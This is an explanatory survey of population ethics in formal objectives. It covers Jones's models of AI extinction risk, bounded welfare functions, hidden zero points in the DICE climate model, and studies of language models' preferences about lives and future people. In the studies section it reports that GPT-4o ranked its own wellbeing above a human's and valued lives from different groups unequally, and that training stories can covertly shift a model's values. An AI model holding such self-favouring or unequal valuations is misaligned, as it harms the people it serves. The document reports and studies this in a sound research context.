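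### Jones's model of growth and extinction risk

The economist Charles Jones has studied how a limit on each person's utility affects the risks worth taking with AI. His working paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, appeared in a journal in 2024. A person's utility in a year depends on consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), or ū + ln c when θ is 1

Here θ is the curvature of utility, as in the formula for discounting consumption, and ū is a constant. Death has a utility of 0. If θ is 1, utility rises without limit as consumption grows, though ever more slowly, but if θ is above 1, utility can't exceed ū. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life for an average American is worth six years of their consumption.

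In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use but has a 1% chance per year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, when the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from 10% growth. With θ at 1, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before they stop, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With θ at 2, the value rises much faster, and people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%. With θ at 3, the total risk is 2%.

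Growth is worth more to the poor. If the yearly risk is 2%, using the AI is worthwhile only for someone who values a year of life at five years' consumption or less. The average American values it at more than that, and so should refuse to use the AI at all. Under logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a third as much as the average American values a year of life at about 4.9 years' consumption, and should accept the risk for a short time.

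In a richer model, the risk of extinction occurs only once, when the AI is launched. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, both with and without a halving of the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the most extreme case, consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| Curvature θ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
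|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When θ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling on utility in each year. Longer lives justify far more risk, because that ceiling doesn't stop extra years from adding to total utility.

New people also add to social welfare in Jones's model, because his social welfare function is a discounted sum over everyone alive at each date. When he lowers the discount rate, net of the birth rate, from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with θ at 2), since extinction now destroys a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. With the birth rate unchanged,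 fewer deaths mean a larger population at every later date, and at the lower discount rate this makes the discounted sum of future population about eleven times as large.

Jones also offers a simpler case with a constant number of births each year and no discounting. If AI doubled everyone's lifespan, a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction. On the total view, doubling the number of births would justify the same risk, even if nobody lived longer. Capping each person's utility therefore makes Jones's planner reluctant to risk extinction for more wealth, but still willing to risk it for more life-years.

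Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes in its central case a 1% risk of extinction from AI over ten years, half of which spending could remove. If only people now alive count, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. Including one future generation as large as the present population, with each new life worth twice the remaining life of an average American, raises it to 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the averages were 8.1% and 18.4%. The best level of spending was zero in a third of the simulations that left out future generations, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Including future people thus roughly doubles the amount, but the interests of existing people alone justify spending a great deal.

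In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that tasks that are hard to automate will delay AI's economic gains, while its dangers may arrive sooner. If so, discounting would reduce the gains more than the losses, and the acceptable risk would be lower than in his earlier models.

### Arguments for and against a ceiling

The main argument for bounding utility is that without a ceiling, tiny chances of vast value can dominate every decision. An AI that maximises total welfare should give up SMALL, which has a certain total of 80, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future worth a million billion, because the gamble's expected total is 1,000. In Jones's model, with θ at 1 or below, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, a result he finds unappealing. A ceiling on social value prevents this. If social value is 1 − e^(−W/50), a gamble that leaves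 nobody if it fails can be better than SMALL only if its chance of success is at least about 80%, however large the prize. A ceiling on each person's utility would not be enough, because the prize could be an enormous number of people.

The drawback is that additional people add almost no value near the ceiling. With the same function, a world with a total welfare of 500 already has a value of 0.99995, so doubling the number of equally happy people adds less than 0.00005. The AI would therefore also accept large losses. If total welfare were 1,000, it would give up half to avoid a one-in-20,000 chance of extinction. This should not satisfy anyone who accepts the total view because every good life matters equally. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* similarly complained that people with bounded or sharply curved utility functions will not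 give up much to achieve wonderful futures or avoid terrible ones.

The function in these examples has a ceiling but no floor, so terrible futures need separate treatment. A world with a total welfare of −500 has a value of about −22,000. The AI would prefer an empty world to SMALL with a one-in-20,000 chance of becoming this terrible world, so tiny chances of very bad outcomes would dominate its choices instead. A designer can add a floor, but then the AI will care little whether a terrible world gets even worse.

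A ceiling on social value can also make an AI reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose the ten people in SMALL could exchange their certain utility of 8 for an even chance of 20 or 0. Each prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is 10. But its expected social value is 0.49, against 0.80 for SMALL, so the AI refuses. This violates both Mennen's condition that an AI should prefer whatever every person prefers and the central premise of Gustafsson and colleagues' theorem. A designer can keep both the ceiling and the condition only by ruling out gambles like this one.

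Most ceilings also make the AI's choice depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect. If social value is W/(W + 50), the AI needs an 80% chance of LARGE before it will give up SMALL. If people long dead had already contributed 1,000 to the total, it would need only 51%. The exponential function avoids this because past welfare reduces the value each option adds by the same proportion. With another curve, a designer would have to estimate the welfare of past people, such as the ancient Egyptians, before the AI could decide how much risk to take.

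## Hidden population ethics in climate-economy models

Since the early 1990s, climate economists have used formal objectives to rank possible futures. Their integrated assessment models join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. In the cost–benefit type, production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming destroys part of what the economy produces. Cutting emissions costs money now and mostly benefits people later. Economists use a computer to search for the path of cuts that scores highest on the model's objective.

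*Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) lists DICE, FUND and PAGE as three widely used models of this type. Economists use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in today's dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US government has used such estimates to assess regulations, so the models' objectives have had some influence on policy.

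As of 2017, all the leading optimising models maximised a discounted sum of everyone's wellbeing. Economists had argued for years about the discount rate, but Scovronick and colleagues found little work on how the models valued population.

### The objective in DICE

William Nordhaus built DICE, the best known of these models. Leaving out scaling constants, its objective is

W = Σ Lₜ × u(cₜ) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ

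Here Lₜ is the number of people alive in year t, cₜ is their average consumption, u is utility and ρ is the rate of pure time preference, which gives later welfare less weight. The formula is a discounted version of the total view, applied to years of life instead of whole lives.

The code of the 2016 version of DICE is public, and GAMS's *nordhausdice.py* reproduces it in full. The population starts at 7.4 billion in 2015 and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 11.5 billion every five years, reaching about 11.1 billion in 2100. Neither policy nor warming can change this path. The studies behind the damage estimates usually included illness and death, as the appendix by Scovronick and colleagues explains, but DICE converts all damage into lost output, so warming makes the modelled world poorer without reducing its population.

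### A constant in the code

With consumption in thousands of dollars, the utility function in the code is

u(c) = (c^(−0.45) − 1)/(−0.45) − 1

The exponent comes from setting the curvature of utility to 1.45. The first "− 1" is a textbook convention that makes utility zero at a consumption of $1,000 a year. The second lowers everyone's utility by one unit, and no comment in the code explains it. Utility is then zero when c^(−0.45) is 0.55, at a consumption of about $3,775 a year.

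This constant is harmless for the model's usual purpose. The population path and discount rate are fixed in advance, so the constant lowers every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change the best carbon price.

The constant matters once the number of people can change. The table compares two possible worlds in a single year, using the same curvature and four different zero points.

| Consumption at which utility is zero | 8 billion people at $20,000 | 14 billion people at $10,000 | Ranked higher |
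|---|---|---|---|
| None (both constants left out) | −4.6 | −11.0 | Smaller population |
| $1,000 | 13.2 | 20.1 | Larger population |
| $3,775 (DICE) | 5.2 | 6.1 | Larger population |
| $10,000 | 1.7 | 0 | Smaller population |

(Scores are in billions of units of utility.)

Leaving out both constants would still favor some population sizes over others. When the curvature is above 1, the bare formula c^(−0.45)/(−0.45) is negative at every level of consumption, so each additional person lowers the total. An empty world scores 0 and therefore ranks above both populations in the table.

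The zero also affects how bad a catastrophe appears. Someone who consumes $2,000 a year has a utility of about −0.4 in DICE. If applied to catastrophes, the objective would rank a collapse that left everyone at that level as worse than human extinction. This comparison never arises in the model, because deaths don't change Lₜ and average consumption stays above $3,775 in every period. But many real people consume less than that. If a modeller gave each person a separate term and let the population vary, the objective would count the births of such people as losses.

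The code lists two numbers under the heading "Scaling and inessential parameters", and the constant in the utility function is not one of them. One of the two multiplies the whole sum and the other is added to it once, so neither could change a ranking even if the population varied.

### Total and average objectives compared

Scovronick and colleagues tested how much the treatment of population affects the results. They ran the 2013 version of DICE with the United Nations' high, medium and low population projections, extended beyond 2100, and with a fourth path on which the population falls much further. For each path, they found the best climate policy under both the standard total and a version without Lₜ, which adds up each period's average wellbeing regardless of population size.

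Under the total objective, the best carbon price in 2025 was 85% higher with the high projection than with the low one, and in 2050 it was 120% higher. Under the average objective, the difference in 2025 was only 5%.

Population affects the best policy in two ways. More people cause more emissions, and the effect matters under both objectives but takes decades to build up. More people also suffer from any given amount of warming, and only the total objective gives a period more weight for that reason. To separate the two effects, the team used one population path for the economy and another for the objective. For the next few decades, the best carbon price followed the path in the objective. The path in the economy became more important late in the century.

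Under the total objective, population growth works like a lower discount rate. If the population grows by 1% a year and the discount rate is 1.5%, the weight on average wellbeing falls by only about 0.5% a year. Switching between the high and low population projections changed policy about as much as switching the rate of pure time preference between 0.1% and 1.5%, a range that covers most of the values economists have argued over.

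This part of the experiment is weaker evidence about population ethics than it appears. When the population is fixed, the total view and the average view over all lives rank policies the same way, so they would recommend the same carbon price. Scovronick and colleagues acknowledge this for a related objective, which divides the discounted total by the discounted number of people. Their average objective differs from the total because it averages within each period and then gives every period the same weight, apart from discounting. Suppose a policy lowers the welfare of each of ten people by 1.5 units now and raises the welfare of each of twenty people by 1 unit later. The total rises by 5, and the average over all thirty people rises by a sixth of a unit. But the sum of the two periods' averages falls by 0.5, because each of the twenty later people counts for half as much as each of the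 ten. The 85% and 5% figures therefore mostly reflect the lower weight given to each person in more populous periods.

In the second comparison, the team used each objective to value the different population paths themselves, with the best climate policy for each path.

| Objective | High projection | Medium projection | Low projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of period averages | 99.5% | 100% | 100.6% |
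| Total, zero at $3,775 | 192.3% | 100% | 40.4% |
| Total, zero at $730.50 ($2 a day) | 144.0% | 100% | 71.1% |

The average objective slightly favours fewer people, while the total objective strongly favours more. The exact percentages mean little, since they depend on where utility is set to zero and would also change if a scaling constant were added to the whole sum. The order is more robust, because the high projection stays ahead of the low one until the zero reaches $43,915 a year, roughly the United Kingdom's GDP per person at the time.

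The models' results conflict with a common policy recommendation. Some researchers favour slowing population growth to limit climate change, for example through girls' education and voluntary family planning. If warming is limited to 2°C, following the low population projection instead of the medium one would save tens of billions of dollars a year in the near term under the total objective. But under the same objective, the value lost by having fewer people is far greater than the savings. Smaller populations would rank higher in a standard model only if its objective were more like the average one, or if there were evidence of other large benefits that DICE leaves out.

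### When climate policy affects survival

A severe enough climate catastrophe could reduce the number of people who ever live. Models that include this possibility cannot treat the population as fixed, so the level of utility set as zero affects which policy is best.

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, studied a collapse that becomes more likely as carbon builds up in the air. They compared two objectives. The first adds up discounted utility until the collapse. The second doesn't discount, but puts the total W through a curve with a ceiling:

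V = (1 − e^(−εW))/ε

Here ε is a small positive number, so V can never exceed 1/ε. Such a ceiling on the value of a whole outcome makes an AI cautious about gambles. The team chose ε so that both objectives would lead to the same long-run interest rate and level of consumption if carbon had no effect on the risk. In that case, an economist could not easily have told from the economy alone which objective was behind it.

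The two objectives differed greatly once emissions raised the risk of collapse. In the low-risk case, tripling the carbon in the air added 0.01% to the yearly chance of collapse. The discounted sum led to almost no change in emissions, while the objective with the ceiling kept carbon below twice its pre-industrial level. The discounted sum led to a similar response only when the additional risk was 100 times as large.

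Much of this difference comes from discounting. If consumption and risk are constant and the two objectives give the same discount rate, a reduction in risk is worth 1 + ρ/μ times as much under the objective with the ceiling, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference and μ is the yearly risk of collapse. With ρ at 1.5% and μ at 0.001%, this factor is about 1,500. When the team lowered ρ to 0.1% and recalibrated, the two objectives recommended very similar policies. The results therefore count against a high rate of pure time preference as much as they support a ceiling.

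The choice of where to set utility to zero had an effect of the same size. Bommier and colleagues set it to zero at the level of consumption people would have after the collapse. Their main case used $1,000 a year, and an extreme case used $10, which they suggest could stand for extinction. For either objective, moving from $1,000 to $10 had roughly the same effect on policy as making the additional risk 100 times larger. This is because, in their formula with a curvature of 2.1, a year at the starting consumption of $6,500 is worth about 0.8 units more than a year at $1,000, but about 144 units more than a year at $10. If extinction is the danger, the $10 figure is a judgement about how much better it is for people to live at $6,500 than for nobody to live at all, rather than a forecast of anyone's income.

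Méjean and colleagues made the choice between total and average views explicit. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, use an objective that can be written as

N^β × (average of u(c) − u(c̄))

where N is the number of people who ever live, the average covers all of them, and c̄ is a threshold level of consumption. If β is 1, this is the total view with c̄ as its critical level. If β is 0, it is the average view, and values in between give compromises. There is no pure time preference, so later generations lose weight only because they may never exist.

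In *When opposites attract*, a later version, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues ranked 250 carbon budgets, or limits on total emissions from 2015 to 2250. The budgets ranged from 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, consistent with 1.5°C of warming, to 5,800 billion, which would cause more than 6°C. In their model, humanity had a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and each degree of warming above 1°C added to that chance.

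With the smallest addition to extinction risk, one in ten million per degree, 10°C of warming for a century would lower the chance of surviving that century only from 90.479% to 90.471%. Even so, with the curvature of utility at 3, moving from the average view to the total view cut the best budget from 5,000 billion tonnes to less than 1,600 billion, or from more than 3°C of warming to about 2°C. On the total view, extinction removes all the welfare of later generations, whereas on the average view it matters only to the extent that those generations would have raised the average.

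At higher risks, where each degree added between 0.1% and 1% to the yearly chance of extinction, the smallest budget was best for every combination of population view and curvature in the study. When each degree added 10%, the best budgets were larger again, because later generations were so unlikely to exist that cutting emissions for their sake achieved little.

Nobody knows which of these risks is realistic. Méjean and colleagues call their calibration illustrative and say that extinction from climate change may be highly unlikely. They also found that the preference for large populations hardly matters at extreme levels of inequality aversion (their term for the curvature). *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result.

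### Weights for rich and poor regions

DICE treats the world as a single region in which everyone has the average consumption. Its regional version, RICE, has twelve regions, so the modellers must decide how much each region's welfare should count. Maximising a plain sum of welfare would require moving huge amounts of money from rich regions to poor ones, because an extra dollar adds more utility where people have less. According to Scovronick and colleagues, the modellers introduced Negishi weights to prevent such redistribution from becoming a policy tool.

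A Negishi weight multiplies a region's utility by an amount that cancels the differences between regions in how much utility an extra dollar adds. If the utility function has a curvature of 1.45, an extra dollar adds 10^1.45, or about 28, times as much utility for someone who consumes $5,000 a year as for someone who consumes $50,000. The richer person's utility therefore gets 28 times the weight, and the weighted sum no longer rises when a dollar moves from the richer person to the poorer one.

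The weights have a reasonable purpose, since climate negotiators cannot redistribute the world's income and may want advice that does not depend on doing so. But they also involve a judgement about whose welfare counts, which is hard to defend ethically. Their effect would be much more extreme in a model that could add people. With DICE's utility function, a life-year at $50,000 is worth about six times as much as one at $5,000. After weighting, it would be worth about 160 times as much, so the objective would strongly favour births in rich regions. Scovronick and colleagues removed the weights from their version of RICE.

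### Does population ethics change climate policy?

The philosopher John Broome argues that climate policy can't avoid population ethics. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) quotes him as saying that much of the expected harm of climate change may come from a small chance of catastrophe, and that much of what is bad about a catastrophe may be the loss of population. Governments have to act even though nobody knows what value to put on that loss, or therefore how much to spend on preventing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also said that the choice between total and average wellbeing will make a great difference to the conclusions.

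Arrhenius and colleagues think this worry may be exaggerated, for two reasons. The first is that different views may recommend the same policy. If the total and average views both rank complete decarbonisation above every other option, it doesn't matter that they disagree about how much worse a 90% cut would be.

Their more realistic example is a programme to improve the education and status of young women in developing countries. The women would live better lives, and some would choose to have fewer children. Average wellbeing would rise, and slower warming would make a long future for humanity more likely. If this adds more expected lives than the lower birth rate removes, the total and average views both favour the programme.

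The agreement depends on that last condition, which cannot be tested in a standard model like DICE. Suppose the programme leads to a billion fewer births this century. If human survival would bring another trillion people into existence, the programme would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points to make up for those births in numbers. If survival would bring only 100 billion, the reduction would have to be 1 percentage point. Under DICE's assumptions, which rule out extinction, the total objective instead favours the larger population by a wide margin.

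Arrhenius and colleagues accept that there may be no option that is best on every view. The views can also disagree about how much worse a 95% cut is than a complete one, which a politician with limited influence may need to know. They mention wild animals as another likely exception, because environmental changes tend to affect the number of animals more than how well each one lives.

Their second reply concerns the proofs that no population axiology can satisfy every plausible condition. These proofs assume that populations can be any size, but real policies will only affect a limited number of people. A policymaker could follow the total view up to some enormous population and leave larger ones unranked, or let extra people count for less and less beyond that point. Arrhenius and colleagues prove that some views of this kind avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion and satisfy versions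 of the other conditions that apply only below the limit.

They then raise a serious objection to their own reply. Suppose the limit is 10⁵⁸ lives, Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create with the energy available in the universe. If an excellent life is worth 100 barely good ones, the limited total view still ranks 10⁵⁸ barely good lives above any population of fewer than 10⁵⁶ excellent lives. Anyone who finds the original conclusion repugnant will probably feel the same about this one. The reply also assumes that the policymaker finds the total view attractive for realistic cases, so it offers nothing to someone who leans towards the average view.

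The modelling results suggest that each side is right about different questions. If the population path is fixed, a government can set a carbon price without choosing a critical level or deciding between the total and the average over all lives. If warming carries a substantial risk of extinction, the views in Méjean's model all support very deep emissions cuts. They differ when that risk is small but not zero, and when the policy is about how many people there should be. Broome's argument concerns a small chance of catastrophe, which is where the choice of view made the most difference.

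Revisions of the models have mostly addressed other problems. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus present DICE-2023, with new carbon and climate modules, a new treatment of non-industrial greenhouse gases and different discount rates. Its recommended policy allows less warming than in earlier versions, and its social cost of carbon is much higher. None of the changes they highlight affects how the objective values additional people.

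### What carries over to AI objectives

A population axiology can go unnoticed for a long time, even in a model that is easy to inspect. DICE's code is a few hundred lines long and anyone can download it, and economists had examined its discount rate closely. But Scovronick and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had previously recognised the conflict between the objective of climate-economy models and the advice to slow population growth. Developers of a learned reward model, which is much harder to inspect, could miss its axiology for just as long.

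The climate results also show that reusing an objective for a new purpose can cause problems. DICE's zero point of $3,775 did no harm while researchers used the model only to compare carbon prices, but it started to matter when they used the same formula to value whole populations. An AI company could likewise write an objective for a system that cannot affect who is born, and later give a similar objective to one that can.

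Climate-economy models are only advisory, so governments can reject a recommended carbon price, and most have set lower ones or none at all. An AI system that acts on its own objective may leave people less opportunity to disagree.

DICE also takes population as given, whereas a powerful AI could choose it. Suppose an AI had $100 trillion of consumption a year to share equally among as many people as it liked, and maximised the sum of DICE's utility function. It would keep adding people until u(c) equalled c × u′(c), where the utility a new person adds equals the utility everyone else loses by sharing with them. It would stop at about $8,600 a head, with a population of 11.6 billion. Without the unexplained second "− 1" in the utility function, it would stop at about $2,300 a head, with a population of 44 billion.

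## What today's models and their guiding documents say about future people

A language model has no readable utility function like the one in DICE, so researchers have to use indirect evidence from company documents that describe how their models should behave and from the answers models give when they must choose between outcomes.

### Company documents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude also uses the document to write example conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on the results.

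The Decoder reports that the principals in the constitution include Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. This list concerns whose instructions Claude should weigh, not whose welfare matters, so it does not commit Claude to presentism. Similarly, a doctor who takes instructions from a pregnant patient can still care about the child's welfare.

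The constitution leaves open whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake. *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* quotes a passage in which Anthropic wants neither to overstate the likelihood of this nor to dismiss it. If every running copy of Claude had its own welfare, Anthropic would be choosing the size of a population whenever it decided how many copies to run. But the moral status of the copies would not settle whether running more of them made the world better, because the total view, the average view and presentism differ on that question even for humans.

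OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can access, understand and help shape, and does not want a few people to hold the benefits or control. This aim concerns how people share in AI and is compatible with any view about how many people there should be.

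Even an explicit rule about future people would be only partial evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models, meaning only consistent patterns in their choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times and presented the options in both orders.

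They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. Only the difference between the means matters, so these utilities have no natural zero, just like the scores of a reward model.

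Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest had a less than 1% chance of a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

To compare lives, the team varied both the number of lives and the group they belonged to, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

"Utility Engineering" found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The newest of the 23 models tested came out in 2024, so these exact rates may not hold for current ones. The rates also compare how much the lives of different groups count, which is a separate question from whether adding a life is an improvement.

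A single exchange rate between two groups can mislead, because the rate changes with N unless both groups have the same a. Suppose the curve is ln N for one group and 0.8 ln N + 2.3 for another. One life in the second group is then worth ten in the first, but a thousand lives in the second are worth only about 2,500 in the first.

The logarithmic curve is consistent with the total view, on which saving a thousand similar lives is a thousand times as good as saving one. The shape of the curve comes from how often a model chooses each option. A model that ranked outcomes strictly by the number of lives, but made more errors when the ratio between the numbers was small, could produce the same curve.

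Gambles could distinguish between these explanations. If ln N measured the value of saving N people, saving 1,000 people for certain would be exactly as good as an even chance of saving a million people or only one. On the total view, the gamble would be about 500 times as good. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued gambles closer to their expected utility, but their examples involve money and elections.

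Their evidence about time also comes from choices about money, here between $1,000 now and another amount one to 60 months later. A hyperbolic discount curve, which gives a reward after time t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), fitted GPT-4o's choices much better than an exponential one. If both curves halve a reward's value after five years, the hyperbolic weight after 100 years is still about 5%, while the exponential weight is about one in a million. The team concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future. Choices about money over delays of up to five years cannot support that conclusion for people born in a hundred years, since there are ordinary financial reasons to want money sooner.

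Forcing a choice causes another problem. When a comparison was close, some models chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". The team averaged over both orders and interpreted these cases as indifference, because this made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. That improvement is good evidence that the models had no strong preference in these cases.

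But on some person-affecting views, outcomes with different populations are incomparable, and a model that must answer with one of two letters cannot express this. A researcher could test for incomparability by slightly improving one option. If a model is indifferent between SMALL and LARGE, raising everyone's welfare in SMALL by a tenth of a point should make it choose SMALL. If it treats them as incomparable, such a small improvement may not affect its choice.

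Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings changed little when they translated the prompts into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. Asking a different kind of question is a harder test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined models' judgements of what a person wanted from flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and found that no single set of dollar values could account for the answers. An AI that has to infer what its principals want for future generations may be no more consistent.

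### Questions about future people

*Story Imprinting* (2026) put 16 questions about the moral importance of the future to GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6. One was whether merely possible people deserve the same moral weight as actual people. Another was whether ethics is fundamentally about benefiting and harming particular individuals or about producing the best aggregate outcome. Most of the others were about practical matters, such as careers, charity and the reliability of long-term forecasts.

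The researchers collected 100 answers to each question, and a language model judged which side each answer took. About 25% of GPT-4.1's answers and 23% of Kimi's favoured the future. GPT-4.1 often gave both sides without choosing, so the remaining answers did not all favour the present.

The researchers also asked the models to choose between 24 pairs of fictional charities, such as one that detects dangerous new pathogens and one that distributes malaria nets. They then trained the models on 6,000 short stories. In half the stories, a character argued for prioritizing future generations, and in the other half, for prioritizing people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, linked the character to an elite or a less prestigious university. The three sets of stories differed only in the names of the universities.

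| Training stories | GPT-4.1, questions | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi, questions | Kimi, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

(Figures are the share of answers, or the average probability of choosing a charity, that favoured the future.)

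Changing the names of the universities raised the share of GPT-4.1's answers that favoured the future from 21% to 55%. The researchers attribute this to models adopting more traits from characters who resemble the helpful assistant they already play. They infer that this assistant is closer to a graduate of an elite university.

The stories in the second row of the table gave both sides equal space and did not link either side to prestige, yet they raised GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the future-focused charity from 16% to 69%. A developer could therefore shift a model's recommendations about the future with training material that looks balanced.

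These results are much weaker evidence about population axiology. They pool all 16 questions, and none involves choosing the better of two populations of different sizes. Someone who thinks creating happy people has no value could still favour asteroid detection or research on antibiotic resistance, because both protect people alive today.

### How people answer

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 5,776 participants more direct questions in nine online experiments, reported in *Population ethical intuitions*. Most used a happiness scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, where ratings above 4 favour the addition or the larger population.

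| Choice | Total view | Average view | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one person at +100 to a million people at 0 | Better | Better | 5.06 |
| Add one person at −100 to a million people at 0 | Worse | Worse | 3.08 |
| 1,000 or 10,000 equally happy people | Larger | Neither | 5.12 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion equally happy people | Larger | Neither | 3.71 |
| 4,000 people at 60 or 6,000 at 40 | Neither | Smaller | 2.35 |
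| 1,000 people at 100 or 100,000 at 90 | Larger | Smaller | 4.79 (quick), 5.04 (reflective) |
| 1,000 people at 100 or a billion at 50 | Larger | Smaller | 2.91 (quick), 3.55 (reflective) |
| 1,000 people at −100, or the same people plus 1,000 at −90 | Smaller | Larger | 4.70 (quick), 4.35 (reflective) |

("Quick" participants had instructions to follow their first reaction, and "reflective" ones to think hard.)

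The first row counts against the intuition of neutrality. Participants thought adding a happy person made the world better, by about as much as adding an unhappy person made it worse. A second experiment, with 369 people, gave the same result whether the world began empty or held ten billion people. The asymmetry appeared in a different form when participants judged whole populations. On average, they thought about 62% of people had to be happy for a world to be better than nothing, even when happiness and suffering were equally intense, though the most common answer was 51%.

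No single view in the table explains the answers. In the last row, participants leaned towards adding a thousand people in terrible suffering because the existing people were suffering slightly more. Reflection moved people towards the total view, but not all the way. Some of the preference for averages may come from trouble with the arithmetic, since only 47% of participants recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40 have the same total happiness. But the pattern was the same among those who answered such questions correctly.

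A developer who used comparisons like these to set a reward model's zero would get very different zeros depending on the question. When participants considered adding one neutral person to a neutral world, they rated the change slightly positive, which implies a zero at or just below 0. Others compared 1,000 people at 100 with the same people plus 1,000 less happy ones. A straight line between their average ratings implies that the added people had to be at about 84 before quick participants saw no loss, and at about 59 for reflective ones. When asked in general terms, however, participants said it was good for people with worthwhile lives to come into existence even if they were less happy than average.

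All the participants were American. *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, a forum post about an independent evaluation of the paper, reports that one evaluator rated it highly but that searches found no follow-up research.

Language models might absorb these intuitions from their training text or from the people who rate their answers, but their moral answers don't simply copy people's. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), most models rejected harming some people to help others and endorsed caring impartially about everyone more strongly than a sample of ordinary people did, although larger models were closer to the human answers. Neither topic involves creating people, so a model could give the same answers whichever population axiology it had.

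### Do these preferences guide what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues found some sign that models' fitted preferences carry over to open-ended questions. When asked questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still answering questions about their preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes that involved saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals, or adopting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If its work won, a sponsor would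 fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

The promised outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred what they produced when urged to try hard 76.8% of the time. The models also did worse work when success would fund something generally harmful.

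Effort is only one way a preference can affect the world, and probably not the most important one for population. When an AI helps a health service allocate money, its recommendations affect who is born, however well it writes them. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. An AI adviser's preferences about future people could therefore matter even if they never make it work harder.

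### How far training on values carries over

If a company wanted its model to hold a particular view on population ethics, that view would have to carry over from the training examples to new decisions. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model played Americans with profiles drawn from census data. Agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the training and test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, each of which appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The test therefore mostly measured how well the model handled new pairings of familiar outcomes, which is much easier than handling a new kind of choice.

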